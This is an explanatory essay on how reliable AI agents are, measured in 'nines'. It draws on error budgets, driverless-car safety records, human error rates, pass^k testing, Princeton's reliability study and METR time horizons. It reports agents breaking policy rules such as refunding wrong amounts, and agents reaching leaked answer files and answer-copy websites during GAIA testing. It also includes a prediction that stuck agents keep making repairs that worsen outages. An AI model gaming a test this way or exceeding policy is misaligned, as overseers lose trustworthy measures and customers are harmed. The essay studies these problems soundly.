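Operators of large websites accept more failures than aircraft makers do, and they plan software changes around the amount of failure they allow. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google does this. A service with a 99.99% target has an error budget of 0.01%, or about 53 minutes of outage a year. Developers can release new features while some of the budget remains. When it runs out, they stop changing the service until the budget recovers, except for urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the failures.

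Google also expects each component that a service can't run without to have one more nine than the service. Suppose the owners of a 99.99% service keep half the error budget for their own mistakes and leave half for the services it depends on, of which there are usually five to ten. Each of those may use only a tenth to a twentieth of the budget, so each needs roughly 99.999%. By the same reasoning, a refund service that must make 99.9% of its decisions correctly would need a language model that is right about 99.99% of the time, or some way of limiting the damage when the model is wrong.

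Correlated failures limit backups here too. Three copies of a service, each available 99.9% of the time, would in theory provide nine nines of availability together. Treynor and colleagues say the real figure is well above three nines but far below nine.

People often respond too slowly to keep a service within its allowed downtime. In one worked example, outages in other services use up 26 of the 53 minutes allowed. That leaves about 17 minutes for each of the service's own expected outages, once they are weighted by how many users they affect. Detecting the problem takes two minutes and getting an engineer to start work takes five, so ten remain for the repair. Treynor and colleagues therefore want software to switch to a backup automatically, because the service has probably exceeded its limit by the time a person does it.

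Google has also found that a very reliable service can make the services that depend on it fragile. Teams were building on one of its internal systems as though it never failed, so Google now deliberately takes that system down in any quarter when it exceeds its reliability target.

An error budget for an agent's decisions would work only if the company kept grading a sample of them, because silent failures would otherwise not be counted against the budget.

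### Driverless cars and the march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led the computer-vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he applied lessons from self-driving cars to AI agents. He said that a demo that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work", as quoted in a VentureBeat guest post. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. He also remembered a nearly perfect demonstration ride in one of Google's self-driving cars around 2014. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

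Karpathy expected agents to take a similar path, because mistakes in software can have serious consequences too. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy meant agents that could do an employee's job, which Karpathy thought would take about ten years. Willison replied that coding agents already existed and were very good. Both can be right, because a programmer usually reads what a coding agent has written.

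If each nine takes the same work, the error rate falls tenfold for every fixed amount of effort. This is much more optimistic than Google's warning that one improvement may cost a hundred times as much as the last. Neither claim is a measurement. Even if each nine does take the same work, it may not take the same time, because AI developers can put far more people and computing power into the next nine than Tesla's team had.

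Driverless cars have outperformed human drivers, at least on injuries. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, although such crashes were so rare that the true reduction could have been anywhere from 39% to 99%. Waymo later put the reduction at about 90% over 127 million miles to September 2025. Waymo's own staff made these comparisons, but US regulators require the company to report its crashes.

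A 90% reduction is one more nine than human drivers have. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers already have nearly eight nines per mile if failure means a death. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death (three divided by the human rate). The injury record is much stronger evidence than the record on deaths.

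The cars also get help from remote workers. In an ambiguous situation, a Waymo car can send a worker a question and use the answer while still controlling its own driving. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of rival Cruise, said in 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving. Cruise said its cars needed help every four or five miles. Karpathy said the companies had moved the person somewhere passengers couldn't see.

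So the safety record reflects the work of the cars and the remote staff together. A car that can stop and ask for help turns many potential errors into delays, so it can be very safe even with only one or two nines of reliability at finishing a trip unaided. An agent could work the same way if it recognises the cases it can't handle and if waiting does no harm.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests about dark traffic lights that some waited in the road and added to the congestion. A company that hires only enough clerks to help its agent on an average day would have the same problem when a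 supplier changes its invoice layout.

### How often people make mistakes

A common objection to demanding many nines of an agent is that people don't reach them either. On single actions, this is true:

| Task | Error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Responding correctly to a control-room alarm, typical | 10% per alarm | 1 |
| The same, with exceptional design and training | 1% per alarm, at best | 2 |
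| Extracting data from medical records | 6.6% of values | 1.2 |
| Typing in research data once | 0.29% of values | 2.5 |
| Typing in research data twice and comparing | 0.14% of values | 2.9 |
| Dispensing a prescription | 1.7% of prescriptions | 1.8 |

The control-room figures come from HSE and are planning assumptions. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors. A manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload them. Otherwise, the manufacturer must change the design.

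The other figures are measurements. Maryam Garza and colleagues pooled data-entry error rates from many clinical studies. In a study published in 2003, Elizabeth Flynn and colleagues observed 50 American pharmacies and found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions.

Organisations get better results than their individual members by arranging work so that one mistake seldom matters. In a careful accounts department, the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details can't also approve payments to that supplier, so two people with different reasons to check would both have to miss an error. Payments go out in a batch at the end of the day, which leaves time to cancel one. Mistakes that still get through may be harmless or easy to undo. Flynn and colleagues judged only five of the 77 pharmacy errors clinically important, about one per 900 prescriptions.

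If two typists made mistakes independently, comparing their entries should miss errors only when both got the same value wrong, less than once in 100,000 values. The pooled error rate for double entry is 0.14%, more than 100 times higher. Some of the gap may reflect harder material, since the single and double rates come from different studies. But a second typist also can't correct a wrong number on the original form, and both may misread the same bad handwriting.

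### Comparing models with people and machines

Copies of one model are probably more alike than two typists are. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. A company can still separate duties between agents, but it needs different models, different information or ordinary code for the separation to help much.

A person and a model with the same error rate can also do different amounts of harm. A clerk who misapplies a tax rule gets only their own invoices wrong, but a model that misapplies it may affect thousands of companies that use it.

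Reliability records in other fields are also more stable than those of AI systems. Rabanser and colleagues note that flight-critical software must behave the same way whenever it receives the same inputs, which language models often don't. An AI system's record is also no longer valid once its model, instructions or tools change. Pan and colleagues warn that reports of AI incidents rarely include how much work the system did, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them. Driverless cars have a useful safety record because companies count miles, and a similar record for agents would require counting tasks or actions.

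The older records are still good evidence about requirements. They give the failure rates that regulators accepted for a given level of harm, and they show that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. We can't use them to determine how many nines a language model has or how fast it will gain more. They also provide no evidence about the effects of conversational training, because systems such as airliners and shutdown valves never had it.

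### Watching a system that seldom fails

Having a person watch a model with too few nines often works less well than expected, for reasons that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Engineers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, and then ask a person to make sure the machine does it properly. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. The operator also loses skill through lack of practice, but has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill.

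Later experiments have put numbers on the attention problem. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%. If a reviewer of an agent's work missed failures at the same rates, the results would be:

| Agent's success rate | Failures the reviewer misses | Failures that get through per 10,000 |
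|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 |
| 90% | 16% | 160 |
| 99% | 30% | 30 |

Improving the agent from one nine to two cuts its failures tenfold, but the failures that reach customers fall only about fivefold. The two-nines agent and its reviewer together achieve 99.7% reliability. They would achieve 99.93% if the reviewer caught failures as reliably as the volunteers found tools when half the pictures contained one. The rule for deciding when a review is worth its cost has the same weakness, because the share of failures a reviewer catches may shrink as the agent improves.

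Checking a refund is different from spotting a tool in a picture. A reviewer with a checklist might do better than Wolfe's volunteers, or might do worse because an agent's mistakes can come with a confident explanation.

Human monitoring of automated systems can fail. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers from becoming complacent about the automation.

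Safety regulators try not to rely on this kind of attention. The FAA prefers automatic monitors to periodic checks by the crew, and wants warnings to arrive while there is still time to act. HSE asks for alarms that are easy to tell apart, each with a simple written response that operators have been trained in, and warns against floods of alarms that overwhelm them. An agent that passes cases to a clerk could meet most of these conditions, but asking a clerk to skim 10,000 finished invoices for the few bad ones meets hardly any.

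People can also come in too late. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) considers a proposal to let AI agents respond first when a company's software breaks, and to call an engineer only when they are stuck. He warns that stuck agents will keep attempting repairs that make things worse. The engineers will then face a problem that was already too hard for the agents, in a system the agents have changed and may still be changing. This is a prediction, but it closely matches Bainbridge's account of the operator who takes over at the worst moment. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training people.

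## Tests that run the same task many times

Most published scores for AI agents come from running each task once and measuring the share that passed. Such a score doesn't show how the failures are spread. Suppose two airline refund agents both average 90%. One always fails the same tenth of cases, perhaps those with a partly used ticket, while the other has a 10% chance of failing each time it runs any case. If the airline runs each case eight times, the first agent gets 90% of cases right every time, but the second does so on only about 43%, because 0.9⁸ is about 0.43.

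### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers have a measure for each side of this difference. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a task has success probability p and its runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A test's score is the average of these values over its tasks. For the two refund agents, the scores are:

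| Runs (k) | Same tenth fails: both measures | Random failures: pass@k | Random failures: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| 8 | 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |

The agent that fails at random looks nearly perfect by pass@k and poor by pass^k. The right measure depends on whether somebody can discard the failed attempts. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can run a model eight times and keep a proof that works, so pass@8 is a fair measure of how useful the model is to them. An airline needs every refund to be correct on the first attempt, so pass^k is the better measure for an agent that issues refunds.

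Testers can estimate pass^k without running tasks in batches of k. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For a task that succeeds in nine of ten runs, this gives 36/45, or 80%, for k = 2. Squaring the observed 90% would give 81%, but that method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often a system succeeds in all k runs of a task, because average accuracy measures what a system can do but not how dependably it does it. But pass^k doesn't measure the number of nines either. A customer's refund normally runs only once, so both agents get 100 of every 1,000 refunds wrong. Pass^k helps show whether the failures recur in the same cases, so that the airline can learn which ones to send to a clerk.

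### τ-bench and newer results

Shunyu Yao and colleagues popularized pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, whose recorded runs Advani examined. In τ-bench, a second language model plays an airline or shop customer, and the agent must follow a written policy and has tools to change bookings or orders. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, passed fewer than half of the tasks, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks.

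Agents have improved a lot since then. On a corrected set of the airline tasks, Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 80.8%. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists OpenAI's model at 79.5%. All three still fall short of one nine.

Results on office work are lower. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, ran 18 models five times on each of several routine business tasks. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that GPT-5.5 came first with a pass^5 of 52%. Several other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, and most models scored in the teens or lower. GPT-5.5 reached only about 60% under the most lenient scoring Toloka tried. If its failures had been random, an average of 60% would have produced a pass^5 of about 8%. The actual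 52% means that GPT-5.5 mostly failed the same tasks each time, like the refund agent that can't handle partly used tickets. Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that models need more work, and its tasks may be unusually hard.

### Twelve measures of an agent

The most thorough study of repeated runs comes from Princeton University. Rabanser and colleagues released it in February 2026 and revised it in June. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over about 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

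They used two tests. One was the airline part of τ-bench, cut to 26 tasks. The other was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and combining what it finds. The study's protocol had six parts:

- It called for five runs of every task. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero.
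- GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task with the same meaning.
- The researchers made tools fail, for example by timing out, with a probability of 20%.
- They changed the format of the agent's surroundings. A departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
- After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.
- GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check.

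They used these runs to calculate twelve measures in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores. The GAIA column comes from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test.

| Group | What a high score means | τ-bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| | Runs use the same mix of actions | 0.88 | 0.71 |
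| | Runs take those actions in the same order | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| | Runs use similar amounts of time and money | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Robustness | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Accuracy holds up when formats change | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| | Accuracy holds up when the request is reworded | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Predictability | Average confidence matches the success rate (calibration) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
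| | Successes get higher confidence than failures (discrimination) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| | Confidence is close to the result on each task (Brier score) | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Safety | Runs break no rules | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| | Violations are mild when they happen | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because averaging could hide the 1% of cases in which an otherwise well-behaved agent does catastrophic harm.

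### Mixed results on the same task

The first measure in the table, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that passed. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes half the time scores 0. A task that passes four runs out of five scores 0.36.

The February version had a mistake in this formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four passes out of five counted as no better than a coin toss. The authors' newsletter had reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses the corrected formula and includes some newer models, shows 55% to 87%. Agents are still inconsistent, but less so than the first reports suggested.

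GPT-5.5 was still inconsistent on the airline tasks. Its 79.5% pass rate matches 62 passes in 78 runs, which suggests that each of the 26 tasks ran three times rather than the planned five. (Five runs each would make 130, and no whole number of passes out of 130 gives 79.5%.) If so, its consistency score of 0.83 means that five tasks had mixed results. GPT-5.5 must then have passed 18 or 19 tasks every time, for a pass^3 of about 70%, and 23 or 24 at least once, for a pass@3 of about 90%. An airline that ran each task only once would have seen some passes that the model could not reliably repeat.

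Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order more. This variation makes a run harder to audit, even if the result is right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more. On GAIA, harder questions made the cost of a run less predictable for most models.

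Some of the inconsistency in newer models may come from their temperature settings, which weakens the comparison with older models. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers ran them at their default settings, which can add randomness that the older models in the study didn't have.

### Rewording, confidence and broken rules

On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when the researchers injected faults into their tools. Rewording the question reduced accuracy more, but the effect varied widely. One agent kept all of its accuracy, while another kept only 66%. Even the agent with the highest overall score on GAIA lost 23% of its accuracy, which would take it from 68.5% to about 53%.

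On τ-bench, rewording did little harm to the performance of most of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the agent has. An airline agent that reads a request slightly differently still has only a few valid actions, while an agent searching the web can take a wrong first step and build on its misunderstanding. A company may therefore make the same model more reliable by limiting the actions it can take.

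Calibration has clearly improved. Older models were often highly confident in work they had got wrong, but the confidence of newer ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, is much closer to their real success rates. Rabanser and colleagues think later-stage training has become better at tempering overconfidence, although they can't confirm this because developers keep their methods private. Experiments that compare models before and after conversational training could test whether it helps or harms calibration.

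Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. It matters more than calibration to a company that wants to send doubtful cases to a clerk. An agent that succeeds on 80% of cases and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which cases to review. Progress on discrimination is uneven. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Princeton's entry for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 for discrimination, so an airline that used its confidence to pick cases for review would do hardly better than picking them at random.

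The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke fewer rules overall, and serious violations were rare. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its airline runs, which is far too many for an agent that pays refunds unattended, even if most of those customers noticed nothing. GPT-4o identified the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is not a fully reliable judge.

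### Has reliability really lagged?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Their overall score measures something different from nines. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and if it reports zero confidence each time, it is also perfectly calibrated. On GAIA, one agent with 25.7% accuracy scores 0.82 overall, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro with 76.2% accuracy and higher than GPT-5.5, which Princeton's *Agent* page lists at 0.79 with 62.8% accuracy. Nobody would choose the agent with 25.7% accuracy to work unattended. The researchers designed the measures so that accuracy alone wouldn't raise them, because they wanted to describe how an agent fails rather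 than how often. This makes it less surprising that accuracy and the overall score have moved at different speeds.

The size of the lag also depends on how it is measured. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, airline accuracy rose from 59.0% to 80.8%, while the overall score rose less, from 0.72 to 0.86. But the failure rate and the distance from a perfect overall score both fell by about half. On GAIA there was a real gap, with failures falling by 61% and the distance from a perfect score by 38%.

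In their newsletter post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable within three years. They don't expect that, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the one before. Their view is close to what Karpathy said about self-driving cars, and it is also a prediction.

The newsletter also considers whether the other measures would still matter if accuracy became high enough. An agent that is always right is also consistent, and it has no failures to predict. The authors accept this in principle but think that for autonomous, high-stakes work, the other measures would stop mattering only at "3-5 'nines' of performance", or 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

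The figure of three to five nines is a judgement, but it is consistent with the cost of review. A $2 check stops saving money at three nines if a failure costs $2,000, and at five nines if a failure costs $200,000. It is harder to tell from this study whether agents are on track. The study covers two tests, each with one scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools), and the researchers warn that another scaffold could give quite different results. The tracker also omits models released after the first half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Still, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would have to eliminate 199 of every 200 failures to reach three nines, and a somewhat better model or scaffold won't do that.

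### Questions that people find easy

When agents fail difficult tests, the difficulty of the work may be the only reason. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google instead collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average was 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

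The failure rate therefore rose from between 2% and 4% to 14%, even on questions that need no expertise. Models chosen for solving very hard problems had less than one nine when they had to get easy ones right every time. The questions came from a pool that models had already got wrong, so the 86% doesn't predict how reliable they would be in ordinary work. The score also covers variants of each question as well as repeats, so it isn't strictly a pass^k score.

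Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a separate test of intuitive judgements about pictures, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common single cause was missing a decisive detail in the picture. An invoice agent that works from scans may have the same problem, and extra reasoning won't help it much if it has misread a digit.

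Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another vision test, eight models each tried 2,876 items three times, and all eight failed the same 461 items on every try. If each model had failed half the items independently of the others, all eight would have failed only about 11 items in common. A company that uses a second model to check the first should expect the second to miss many of the first model's errors, even when the two come from different developers.

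An item that every model fails may also have a wrong answer in the key.

### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys are common enough to change results. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 in 2025. Some had a wrong answer in the key, and others had ambiguous instructions.

Removing those tasks raised scores sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 52.8% on the original set to 71.8% on the corrected one. Its calibration score rose from 0.56 to 0.77, because an agent looks overconfident when it solves a task, reports high confidence and is marked wrong. The tasks with errors may also have been harder, which could explain some of the rise. Consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably across the agents, so the faulty tasks can't explain everything that Rabanser and colleagues found.

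Errors in the answer key distort the results more as the agent gets more reliable. Suppose 1% of the answers in a key are wrong, and an agent that does those tasks correctly is marked wrong. An agent with three nines then scores about 98.9% and one with five nines about 99.0%. Those scores are too close to distinguish the two agents, and nearly all the recorded failures are mistakes in the key. Measuring three nines requires a key with an error rate well below one in 1,000. People who type in research data in a single pass get about one value in 350 wrong, so somebody has to check a key of that quality several times, ideally by looking again at every case that a good agent fails.

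Tests can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. The Princeton researchers found three ways their agents could get the answers to GAIA. The file with each question also held its answer, in a folder the agent could open. Some folder names revealed which test it was. Agents also sometimes went straight to websites that had copies of the answers. The researchers also found faults that had unfairly lowered agents' scores, including a missing piece of software that made them fail every task with an Excel file. They report that the final version fixes all of these problems. A company that writes its own test can make the same mistakes, and a few leaked answers would be enough to make an agent with two nines of reliability appear to have three.

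### How many runs it takes to prove a number of nines

Even with a perfect key, a test needs many runs to show that failures are rare. If an agent fails a share f of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − f)ᴺ. After N runs without a failure, the highest failure rate we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − f)ᴺ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives f ≈ 3/N, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the figure of 250 million miles for driverless cars comes from it.

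| Success rate to prove | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

An agent's success rate has to be higher than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of proving the claim. An agent with a success rate of exactly 99.9% would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure, compared with 74% for an agent with a success rate of 99.99%.

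The runs also have to cover enough different cases. An agent that always fails on partly used tickets will pass all five runs of 26 airline tasks if none of the tasks involves such a ticket. For failures of this kind, only the number of different tasks counts. After a perfect score, the failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, although the rule of three would give a limit of about 2.3% if all 130 runs counted separately. A perfect score on the corrected τ-bench airline tasks would therefore not quite establish one nine on new requests of the same sort. A perfect score on GAIA's 165 questions could at most rule out a failure rate above about 1.8%.

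A few failures in a public test of this size are enough to show that an agent falls short of three nines, but such tests are too small to show that an agent reaches them. A company that needs proof has to grade a random sample of its own real cases. An airline with 1,000 refunds a day would have 3,000 cases in three days, and grading them at $2 each would cost $6,000. Proving five nines would take 300 days and $600,000.

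An agent rarely stays the same for that long, and results from an old configuration may not hold for a new one. When the Princeton researchers updated their tracker in June 2026, all three developers had replaced their leading models since January.

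## Estimates of how long a task an AI can do at 99% success

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates time horizons for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR expects the model to succeed at a stated rate. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success, but much unattended work needs 99% or more. Others have used METR's data to estimate 99% horizons. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, their estimates of the 99% horizon range from under a minute to about 15 minutes.

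### How METR measures a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An expanded version from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to at most 30 hours, and a program can grade all of them.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

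METR then runs the model on every task, usually six to eight times, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × log₂(h/t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope b measures how much the odds of success improve each time the task length halves. Solving for t puts the horizon for success rate p at ln(p/(1 − p))/b halvings below the 50% horizon. For 80% success, the logarithm is 1.39, so a slope of 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement.

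METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an agent can work alone. The people METR times are new to the work, so an employee who knows the project would need less time for the same task.

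### The published figures

Claude Opus 4.6 was the leading model on this measure in March 2026, when METR (2026) published a study of its own modelling choices. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% figure is very uncertain, and Ajeya Cotra of METR gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). When METR excluded its public tasks, the 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

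In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models were weaker where the work needed judgement. They also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

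Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. But an agent at its 80% horizon still gets one task in five wrong. If checking a task costs $2 and catches every mistake, skipping the check saves money only when a mistake costs less than $10.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time, and the result would depend more on METR's choices of method and on any broken tasks. By the rule of three, showing 99% success at a single length takes about 300 different tasks without a failure, which is more than METR has for all lengths combined. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model would appear to have a 99% horizon.

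### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a way round this. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he suggested that agents have a roughly constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, success decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

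p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is the inverse formula for chain length, with minutes of human work in place of steps, and it also assumes that every part must succeed.

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is a seventh, and the 99% horizon is 1/70. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Its 80% horizon was therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data.

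People didn't fit the pattern as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that this might be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the curve mixes people of different ability.

### A hazard that falls

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

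p = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can get before failure becomes likely. The shape κ determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and if κ is below 1, it falls.

Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model. For people it was about 0.37, so their hazard falls much faster than the models' does. Larger and more capable models had better scale parameters, but their shape parameters didn't show the same improvement. Hamilton warns that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for older models that failed almost every task.

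Ord accepted the result within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the consistency across models "convinces me he is right". If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower shape, whose hazard falls faster, does better on longer tasks but worse on shorter ones, because more of its failures come early. Its 99% horizon is therefore shorter.

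How much shorter the 99% horizon is depends on the shape parameter. Hamilton says the best models cluster between 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord says the models cluster around 0.6. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a shape of 0.9 gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, and a shape of 0.6 gives 50 seconds.

Hamilton concludes that models "get better over time" within a task, but METR's data can't establish that. They show whether a run passed but not when it went wrong, so estimates of the hazard in the tenth hour come from comparing ten-hour tasks with different, shorter tasks. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard half of its tasks and 100 hours on the easy half. Across all tasks, it has a 25% chance of failing in the first hour. If it gets through ten hours, its chance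 of failing in the eleventh is under 1%, because nearly all the tasks still running are easy ones, even though its hazard on each task hasn't changed.

### The 99% horizon of a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours

Sixteen hours, or 960 minutes, is the longest horizon that METR considered its tasks able to measure in May 2026. The three curves give these 99% horizons for a model at that limit:

- With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) = 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. That makes 14 minutes.
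- With a logistic slope of 0.6 per doubling, it lies ln(99)/0.6 = 7.66 halvings below. Dividing 960 minutes by 2^7.66, which is about 202, leaves just under five minutes.
- With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the ratio is 0.0145^(1/0.6) = 0.00086. That makes 50 seconds.

The same formulas give the other horizons:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
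| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 14 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 16 min | 42 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 5 min | 50 s |
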